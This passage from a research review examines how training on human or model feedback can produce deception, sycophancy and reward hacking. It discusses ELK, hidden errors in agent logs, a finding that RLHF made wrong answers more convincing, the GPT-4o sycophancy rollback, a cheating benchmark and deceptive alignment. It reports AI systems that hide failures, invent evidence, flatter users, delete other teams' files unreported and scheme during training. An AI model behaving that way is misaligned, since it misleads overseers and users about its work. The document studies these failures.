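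The direct translator seems simpler at first, because it needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's state, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. If so, a penalty on complexity, such as weight decay, might be enough to make the reporter honest.

Christiano and colleagues thought this would not work reliably, because the size of the human simulator depends only on the human, while the direct translator can get longer as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from ours. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, the rule for counting the people in it could be very long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator takes a million bits to state and the direct translator takes 100 bits for each variable in the predictor. The human simulator is then simpler than the direct translator for any predictor with more than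 10,000 variables.

They were more hopeful about penalising computation time. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the direct translator can read the result, while the human simulator has to infer it from the evidence again. That advantage could last as predictors grow, but only if the training questions require a lot of computation from the human simulator. They left open whether anyone could build such a dataset.

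Another proposal was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, most of which the human simulator ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a dishonest reporter could get around this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without being any more honest.

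Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that a training method could fail, not that it probably will. They say their example of a predictor that thinks in low-level physics is not particularly realistic. But their argument does mean that answering honestly isn't always simpler than simulating a human's answers, so a measurement on a small model might not hold for a larger one whose concepts are less familiar to people. Language models may also start with part of a human simulator, since pretraining teaches them to predict what people write, including their mistakes.

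### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

The two reporters earn the same reward in training if the labels are right. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens to the reward when an evaluator sees only part of what a model did, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever attempt has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training ignores the missing information, so it maximises the value that the work appears to have. For each attempt, they define

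overestimate = max(0, apparent value − true value)

and define the underestimate the other way round. Their term for deception is deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to the policy with the highest true value, if it meets both of these conditions:

- its average overestimate is higher
- its average apparent value is higher.

Like Steinhardt's definition of deception, this one leaves out intent.

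In their simplest example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install a package called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also use a command that hides error messages from the log, and hiding a failure subtracts another point because people dislike it. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (−5 in total) or stopped after the drivers (1 in total), and so values such a log at −2.

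| Policy | Value if CUDA installs | Value if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors, true and apparent value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors, true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Hide errors, apparent value | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors raises the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5 while the true value falls from 3.5 to 3.0. The average overestimate rises from zero to 1.5, so the policy meets both conditions. When Lang and colleagues simulated standard training with these numbers, the agent learned to hide its errors.

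The evaluator could prevent this by being more suspicious. Training stops favoring hiding errors once the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a five in six chance (about 83%) of concealing a failure. But suspicion can also lead to bad work. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers and collect 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible has an average value of −2.5, which is worse than stopping but looks better to the evaluator, so training selects it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means that a policy lowers the evaluator's average underestimate but achieves less true value.

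Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these two problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. The gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves. For example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always hides errors would correctly interpret a log that shows none. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

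They also tried giving the learning algorithm an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs. This led to the best policy in three of four test cases, but not in the example above. In that example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so the evaluator's choices can't show how much the evaluator values each kind of success.

These results don't depend on learnability. The agent chooses among a few policies, and it can hide an error by adding one piece of text to a command. Missing information can therefore lead the agent to choose a shortcut because of reward alone, even if the honest policy is just as easy to learn.

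### A test with human judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary feedback training has this effect on language models. One task was to answer questions about long stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the other was to solve difficult programming problems from APPS. They used 250 questions from each dataset to compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

The story judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. No judge knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and all of them earned more money for correct judgments.

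No person scored answers during training. For the stories, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs: a task-specific one trained on human ratings of arguments about such stories, and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. Results from the full set of tests, which defined correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49.

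After training, people approved more answers in all three settings, but correctness barely improved.

| Setting | Change in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

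The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong answers were. In the first setting, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

These figures also indicate where the extra approval came from. Judges make an error when they accept a wrong output or reject a right one. If correctness stays the same, then

change in accepted wrong outputs = (change in approval + change in error rate) ÷ 2

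with everything measured as a share of all outputs. For programming, this gives (14.3 + 14.4) ÷ 2, or about 14 points, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For the stories, accepted wrong answers rose by about 11 points with the task-specific reward model and 8 with the general one. With the task-specific model, judges also accepted about 5 points fewer right answers. Training seems to have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, as well as making answers more convincing overall.

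Error rates rose for 71% of the judges in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in programming, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. The judges also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes for the stories before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

### How the wrong answers became convincing

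The story model invented evidence even before reinforcement learning, but this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, its inventions were more persuasive. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot.

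The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The judges had to rely more on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one comparison, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

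It's less certain that the programming model learned anything about people. Training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and people happened to write simple tests too. A model that learned to handle only simple cases would fool them without learning how they judge programs.

### Rewarding correctness directly

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded an answer about a story only if it was right, and a program only if it passed every test. People then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

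Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. On the stories, the reward didn't encourage better explanations, so the arguments were often unconvincing. Many judges answered "unsure", which counted as not approving. On the programs, judges became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

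This comparison shows that changing the reward can change the result. The model could learn at least part of the intended skill from the same starting point, so the main runs didn't fail to teach it merely because it couldn't be learned. But the comparison doesn't show which behaviour was easier to learn, because the two kinds of run never rewarded accuracy and persuasion equally.

The programming runs come closer to a test of learnability. In the main run, a program that passed only the two simplest tests earned the same reward as a fully correct one, so a difference in reward can't explain why the model became more convincing but hardly more correct. Correctness improved when only correct programs earned a reward. Partly correct programs may have been easier to learn, or they may have been more common at the start, which would also have given them an advantage under reinforcement learning.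 Wen and colleagues didn't measure ease of learning and initial frequency separately.

### A disputed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code behind these experiments and found two problems with the story task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument that sounded good but couldn't directly check whether it was right. The model in training received only the opening of each story, because the code cut the prompt to fewer than 500 tokens. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question.

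They reran the training with the general reward model. With the original setup, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. Each trained model also gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The starting model, which Wen and colleagues had released, already chose B 88.5% of the time. Because the models were hardly choosing between the answers, any improvement must have come almost entirely from the arguments.

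Chandna and colleagues then made several changes at once. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's instructions so that it would rely on quotations from the story but not on invented ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

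With the full story, the model learned a good deal of the intended skill even though its reward came from a general model of human preferences. This is strong evidence against concluding that feedback training generally teaches persuasion instead of accuracy. But it doesn't disprove the persuasion effect, because no people judged the new model's answers. Accuracy could rise to 72% while the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

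The cause of the improvement isn't fully clear either. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but another of their runs doesn't fit that explanation. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. By their definition, reward hacking had disappeared even though the information was still missing, so the new model or the new instructions must have contributed. Their definition is also narrow because it requires accuracy to fall. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance has still found a way to score well without the intended skill.

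Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limits were deliberate. They argued that a hurried person can't check a long article either, and that judges in earlier research had also worked without the full text. They added that shortened inputs are common where computing power is limited, and that they never instructed or trained the model to deceive. The first point is a reasonable defence of a weak evaluator, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model that had to answer, since people who ask a model questions about a document normally give it the document.

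The shortened stories also affect the appendix. If the correctness runs used them too, a model that correctly answered every question for which the shortened story had enough information, and guessed the rest, would be right about 56% of the time, although clues in the wording of the options might raise this. The story results would then show only that a small part of the skill was learnable. The programming results are less affected, since the code shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions. However, it also limited programs to 384 tokens, which ruled out some correct solutions and may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read.

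Chandna and colleagues found problems in all three settings but reran the training in only one, the story task with the general reward model. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products optimised for user feedback, a setting closely tied to sycophancy.

### An experiment that would isolate learnability

In the original story runs, nearly everything favoured persuasion. The model seldom had the information it needed to be right, so the intended skill was hard or impossible to learn. The reward model couldn't check whether an answer was right, so accuracy earned little reward. Chandna and colleagues removed both problems at once, and removing each one separately would be a useful first step. If only the model being trained has the full story, it can learn to be accurate but gets little reward for it.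 If only the reward model has the story, accuracy is rewarded, but the model being trained usually lacks the information to be right.

A proper test of relative learnability would have to reward accuracy and persuasion equally. An output could earn 1 if its answer is right or if a fixed judge model without access to the story finds its argument convincing, with no bonus for doing both, and 0 otherwise. Researchers could make accuracy harder by choosing questions whose answers depend on several distant passages, and persuasion harder by raising the score an argument needs to count as convincing.

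Making a behaviour harder usually also makes it succeed less often at the start, which would confuse learnability with initial propensity. The researchers could use a little supervised fine-tuning to bring both behaviours to the same starting rate, perhaps 10%. They would then train copies of this model on each behaviour separately and count the updates needed to reach, say, 60%. They have to measure learnability after the fine-tuning because fine-tuning could change how quickly the model learns either behaviour.

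Finally, they would reward both behaviours in the same run, with several repeats to allow for chance. If accuracy takes 200 updates to learn on its own and persuasion takes 400, accuracy should dominate. If harder questions raise accuracy's figure to 800, persuasion should dominate instead, even though the rewards and starting rates haven't changed. If the dominant behaviour doesn't switch as the relative difficulty changes, relative learnability isn't a useful predictor here.

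People would need to judge only the finished models, to test whether arguments that convince the judge model also convince humans. Wen and colleagues' study took 150 hours of human judging, so having people score every training run would be much harder than testing a few models at the end.

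## Do larger models and more feedback training produce more sycophancy?

Feedback training can teach a model to correct mistaken users, which requires finding the right answer, or to flatter them, which requires identifying what they believe. If relative learnability decides which one the model learns, sycophancy should rise with model size only when larger models improve faster at identifying users' beliefs than at finding the right answer.

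Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user whenever it recognises the user's belief and doesn't know the answer. A small model that recognises the belief half the time and knows the answer half the time agrees with 25% of mistaken users. A larger model that recognises the belief 90% of the time and knows the answer 60% of the time agrees with 36%. If the larger model instead recognises the belief 60% of the time and knows the answer 90% of the time, it agrees with 6%.

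Whether sycophancy should fall as models get larger also depends on the test. If a prompt says "I think the answer is B", even a small model can tell what the user believes, so a larger model mostly gains knowledge and should be less sycophantic. Knowledge can't help on questions with no right answer, so sycophancy there should stay level or rise. Both kinds of test give only indirect evidence, because comparing finished models of different sizes doesn't measure how quickly training improved their knowledge or their ability to tell what the user believes.

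### The early record

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that larger models agreed with users more often, but that RLHF made little difference. The researchers used a language model to write short biographies of imaginary users with views on politics, philosophy or language research. Each user then asked a multiple-choice question on which people disagree. The researchers tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and varying amounts of RLHF. The largest agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on the philosophy and research questions. Models with only pretraining agreed about as often as those trained with RLHF.

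These questions have no agreed answer, so the rise with model size could come entirely from larger models reading the biography better. A model that simply continues text might also agree because people with similar views often talk to each other online.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, ran three of these opinion tests on Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions) also increased agreement, although it involves no human approval of the model's answers.

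They also tested false sums. The models rejected these sums when asked about them neutrally but often accepted them when the user said they were correct. Lack of knowledge can't explain this difference, so the calculation above is too simple. Brief fine-tuning on examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the answer reduced sycophancy considerably.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examines what the feedback itself rewards. In about 15,000 human comparisons of two responses, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. On a set of common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a well-written sycophantic response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but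 on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

How much the reward favours flattery therefore depends partly on how well the model can explain a correction. A larger model might explain corrections better, which would reduce the advantage of agreeing. Selecting answers with this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

The early studies disagree about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's pretrained models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

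### How much comes from preference training?

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training, meaning RLHF and similar methods. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They used three measures:

- SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question after the user argues against it.
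- The opinion test is the one that Perez and colleagues devised. With two options, 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as reassuring people who ask for advice when they are in the wrong.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
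| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. On the opinion test, however, that percentage overstates how much sycophancy was already present, because a neutral model scores 50%. Fine-tuned OLMo exceeded 50% by only about two thirds as much as the released model did.

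Most of OLMo's remaining rise on that test, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers an automatic check could verify, so human approval can't be the direct cause of that part. Soubki and colleagues had found that a model can learn to copy a user's guesses even when only correct answers earn reward. This might explain the rise, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

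They also asked which training data could have taught the behaviour. In each model, they found a direction in the internal activity that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing. Pushing the activity along this direction roughly doubled the sycophancy of SmolLM3 and Tülu, but hardly changed OLMo's. The supervised fine-tuning and preference training data activated the direction about equally per example. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and in all three families it included the four datasets with the strongest activation.

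This evidence is only correlational, and it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. In the preference data of all three families, the chosen answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones. Stronger models that had already been through preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and they could have passed on a habit they learned from people's preferences.

These results suggest that a forecast of the feedback stage should depend heavily on initial propensity. The models were already sycophantic when that stage began, so they had little new to learn.

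### Agreeing with a claim and giving in to an objection

Other studies find that preference training is the main cause, and some find that pretrained models hardly give in. Yao and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from combining two behaviours: deferring to a claim in the original prompt and abandoning an answer after the user objects.

They tested 13 copies of models from five families, all with seven or eight billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added claim, such as "I think the answer is B". For each question, the researchers calculated

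lead = ln(probability of the model's answer ÷ probability of the claimed answer)

and recorded the push, which is the amount by which the claim reduced that lead. The claimed answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a pretrained model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the answer the user claims is right 20%. Its own answer's lead, measured as the log of the ratio, is ln(3), or about 1.1. After further training, the probabilities might be 95% and 1%, for a lead of about 4.6. If the user's claim reduces the lead by 2 in both cases, the model changes its answer before the further training but not after. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that training had made the model less sycophantic, even though the claim influenced it equally both times.

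This is close to what happened. Post-training made the lead about two to twenty times larger, depending on the family and dataset, while accuracy changed much less on most datasets. Models therefore changed their answers less often, but the claims still influenced them. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of being wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind, pretrained models and their released versions gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases.

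Just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of attributing it to a professor, so some of the measured sycophancy is a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared rather than deference.

The pattern was different when the user objected to the model's answer by saying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Many released models abandoned more than half of the answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they had the most confidence. This tendency appeared as early as supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu family and increased it in the OLMo family, so the direction of the change depended on the training recipe.

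When the user replied with a sentence naming another answer, the released models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had originally got right. Putting the same sentence in the original prompt had changed only 12–52% of answers. Most of the released models switched almost as often when they were confident in their original answer as when they were not, though Qwen2.5 still switched less often when it was confident.

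The wording of the objection could also explain why the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the starting point for Tülu 3, abandoned 59% of its correct answers in Yang and colleagues' tests but kept most of them in Yao and colleagues' test with a bare objection. SycEval's rebuttals are stronger, and some include justifications and citations. When Yao and colleagues' objection named an alternative, the same model switched about half the time. The tasks also differed, so wording may not be the whole explanation.

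*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval varies the timing and strength of the user's objection together, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to either one. It also describes earlier work that found a model's measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

### What newer comparisons show about size

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia still say that sycophancy tends to rise with scale, but two of the three studies they cite for this are those by Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues. More recent tests don't show a general rise.

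Yao and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14, 32 and 72 billion, on one dataset of exam questions. Claims swayed models of every size, and the larger pretrained models resisted only slightly better than the small ones. By this measure, knowing more and reading the user better made little difference. However, a larger model may also give in less often overall because it knows more answers, and the test would miss this because it counts only questions that the model can answer correctly without the claim.

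*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a strong effect in the opposite direction among small models that score fantasy characters from images and text. Larger models were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size, but the reported significance implies that the calculation included only six models. The larger models' scores also matched the images better, so they may have been less sycophantic because they identified more of what the images showed.

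The results loosely fit the prediction. Agreement with users rose with model size on opinion questions, where knowledge doesn't help, and fell on a task where the evidence was in the image. But the tests differ in models, training and date, and none measured how fast a model learned to infer users' views or to find answers, so they can't show that relative learnability caused the pattern.

### How reward alone can produce sycophancy

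Feedback training can make a model more sycophantic even if flattery is no easier to learn than accuracy. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy again multiplies the starting odds of a flattering answer over an accurate one by exp(reward gap ÷ β).

Suppose a model tells an agreeable falsehood 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. The falsehood receives 0.5 more reward than the correction, and β is 0.25. At the optimum, the odds of the falsehood rise from 0.25 by a factor of exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which brings its probability to about 65%. Learnability affects how training approaches this optimum but doesn't change the optimum itself.

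With the same rewards, a model that initially stated the falsehood 2% of the time would end up stating it only 13% of the time. Larger models could therefore end up less sycophantic than smaller ones under the same biased reward, because they start out more confident in the right answer.

The reward gap also varies between prompts, so sycophancy can rise overall even when the truthful answer earns more reward on most of them. Suppose flattery earns 0.5 more than the truthful answer on 35% of prompts and 0.5 less on the other 65%, with the starting rate still at 20%. The rate of flattering answers rises to 65% on the first group and falls to about 3% on the second. The average rises to 25% because a rate of 20% can rise further than it can fall.

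Average reward can also give the wrong prediction within a single prompt, because the formula gives exceptional rewards extra weight. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while nine in ten flattering answers earn nothing and the tenth earns 2. Flattery earns less on average (0.2). With a strong penalty (β = 2), flattery falls from 20% of answers to about 19%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.25), it rises to about 91% because the few highly rewarded flattering answers dominate. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, sycophancy increases when agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(reward ÷ β) than corrections. The average reward determines the direction of change only when training changes the model slightly.

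They trace the gap to the people who compare answers. A standard reward model turns each preference into log-odds, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If raters choose the flattering answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds favour correction. Simply counting the pairs that leaned towards flattery would give the wrong direction.

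To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they told a model to write 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. This measures the reward models' bias, not how often a model would endorse a mistake without being told to.

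They then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and decreased on the others. This is good evidence that reward can be enough to increase sycophancy without further training, since the procedure only selects among answers the model could already give.

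The result doesn't establish that reward explains all the sycophancy in a trained model. The model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward gap from the effect of how quickly training could act on it.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the problem, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

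OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in reward might increase sycophancy. Suppose the main signal gives an agreeable falsehood 0.2 less reward than a correction, and the new signal gives it 0.4 more. If β is 0.25 and the model starts out giving the falsehood 20% of the time, the optimal rate is 10% under the main signal alone and 36% under both. The model is the same size in each case, and flattery is equally easy to learn.

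Thumbs ratings may be especially biased because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic than independent rating does, since someone with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. They haven't tested this. The GPT-4o episode isn't a test of it either, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its account of the cause as an early assessment.

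OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy, for reasons that also matter for forecasting. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Researchers had already studied this shortcut, but OpenAI had no release test for it and nobody had measured it on this model. The users' approval, which counted in favour of release, was also part of what had gone wrong.

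OpenAI later trained directly against sycophancy by scoring responses for it and using the scores as a reward signal, according to its GPT-5 system card (August 2025). On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. The newer and presumably more capable model was less sycophantic, but the training against sycophancy is enough to explain the drop.

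Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest such correction. When the user is wrong, it subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep them at their starting rate. In the example where flattery rises from 20% to 65%, the deduction is 0.5, the whole reward gap. In practice, this requires a detector that can distinguish answers that endorse the user's claim from neutral ones, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

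### Reward hacking and capability

Findings on how model size affects other kinds of reward hacking are equally mixed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different capability with deliberately flawed rewards, on tasks such as traffic control and managing a pandemic. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one. In one traffic task, the reward was the cars' average speed instead of their travel time. Small networks helped cars merge onto a motorway, but larger ones learned to block the entrance, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast while other cars waited. Some of these changes in behaviour appeared abruptly as capability increased.

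Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models. A large reward model stood in for human judgment and supplied the labels for training smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then trained a policy on a small reward model's scores and checked it against the large one. In reinforcement learning, the true score followed

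d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true score peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is back to zero at about 148, even if the score used in training keeps rising.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models allowed more real improvement before the decline. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but it exploited the reward model's mistakes no more than the smaller one did. Pan and colleagues' larger agents had to discover a strategy that smaller ones missed, whereas both of Gao and colleagues' policies may have been able to find the reward model's errors. If so, capability matters most for shortcuts that are hard to find.

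The most capable current models don't cheat the most. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

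| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The benchmark covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and its definition of cheating includes more than fooling an evaluator. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is harmful carelessness or worse, but a model could do it without having learned anything about how its work is scored.

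Low rates can also result from missed cases. The UK's AISI, which uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations, treats the rates it finds as lower bounds for this reason.

These comparisons can't show how much of the difference comes from size. Developers seldom publish the size of their strongest models, and the models also differ in training data, which can establish a habit before feedback training begins. They differ in reward design too, and the GPT-4o update shows that changing it can alter a model's behaviour within a single release. Some developers also train specifically against cheating or flattery, so a low rate may reflect that effort.

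The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that how these companies train their models matters. But Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer doesn't predict the rate either. Separating the causes would require models of several sizes trained with the same data, rewards and corrections. Yao and colleagues' comparison of model sizes within the Llama and Qwen families comes closer to this than the tracker does, although developers may also train different sizes in the same family differently.

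## Do these results extend to models that aim at their grader or deceive deliberately?

A model that never cheats on a benchmark may be doing the tasks as intended, or it may be reward-seeking, meaning that it does whatever it predicts the evaluator will reward. A reward-seeking model behaves honestly on any test where it predicts that honesty will be rewarded, so a low cheating rate can't rule out reward-seeking.

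Deceptive alignment, also called scheming, requires a further step of reasoning. A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal that its developers didn't intend, and it behaves well in training because it reasons that otherwise they would change the goal or not deploy the model. None of the shortcuts described so far requires such a goal or such reasoning, since a model can flatter users or hard-code test results without planning beyond the task.

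For years, researchers debating whether training favours such models relied mostly on assumptions about which kinds of model are simpler or develop first. Experiments on trained models came later and deal more with reward-seeking than with scheming.

### The argument from simplicity

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares three kinds of model that would behave equally well in training:

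- An internally aligned model has the intended goal built into it.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the intended goal, which it looks up in its own knowledge of what people want.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and behaves well as a means to it.

Hubinger argues that if training favours the simplest model, it may well produce a deceptive one. A model with the intended goal needs either a long description of what people value or a pointer to exactly the right concept. Almost any long-term goal gives a deceptive model a reason to behave well, so training can produce whichever goal is shortest to state. The reasoning that deception requires adds little complexity, because a capable model must be able to plan anyway. A bias towards fast computation would count against deception, since a deceptive model has to work out its reasons for behaving well again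 and again.

The argument depends on training being biased towards goals that are short to state, which the experiments on description length didn't test. They measured one feature at a time, such as a digit's colour. To do the same for goals, researchers would need examples on which Hubinger's three models behave differently, but by assumption training contains none. The direct translator and the human simulator pose the same problem when all the labels are right.

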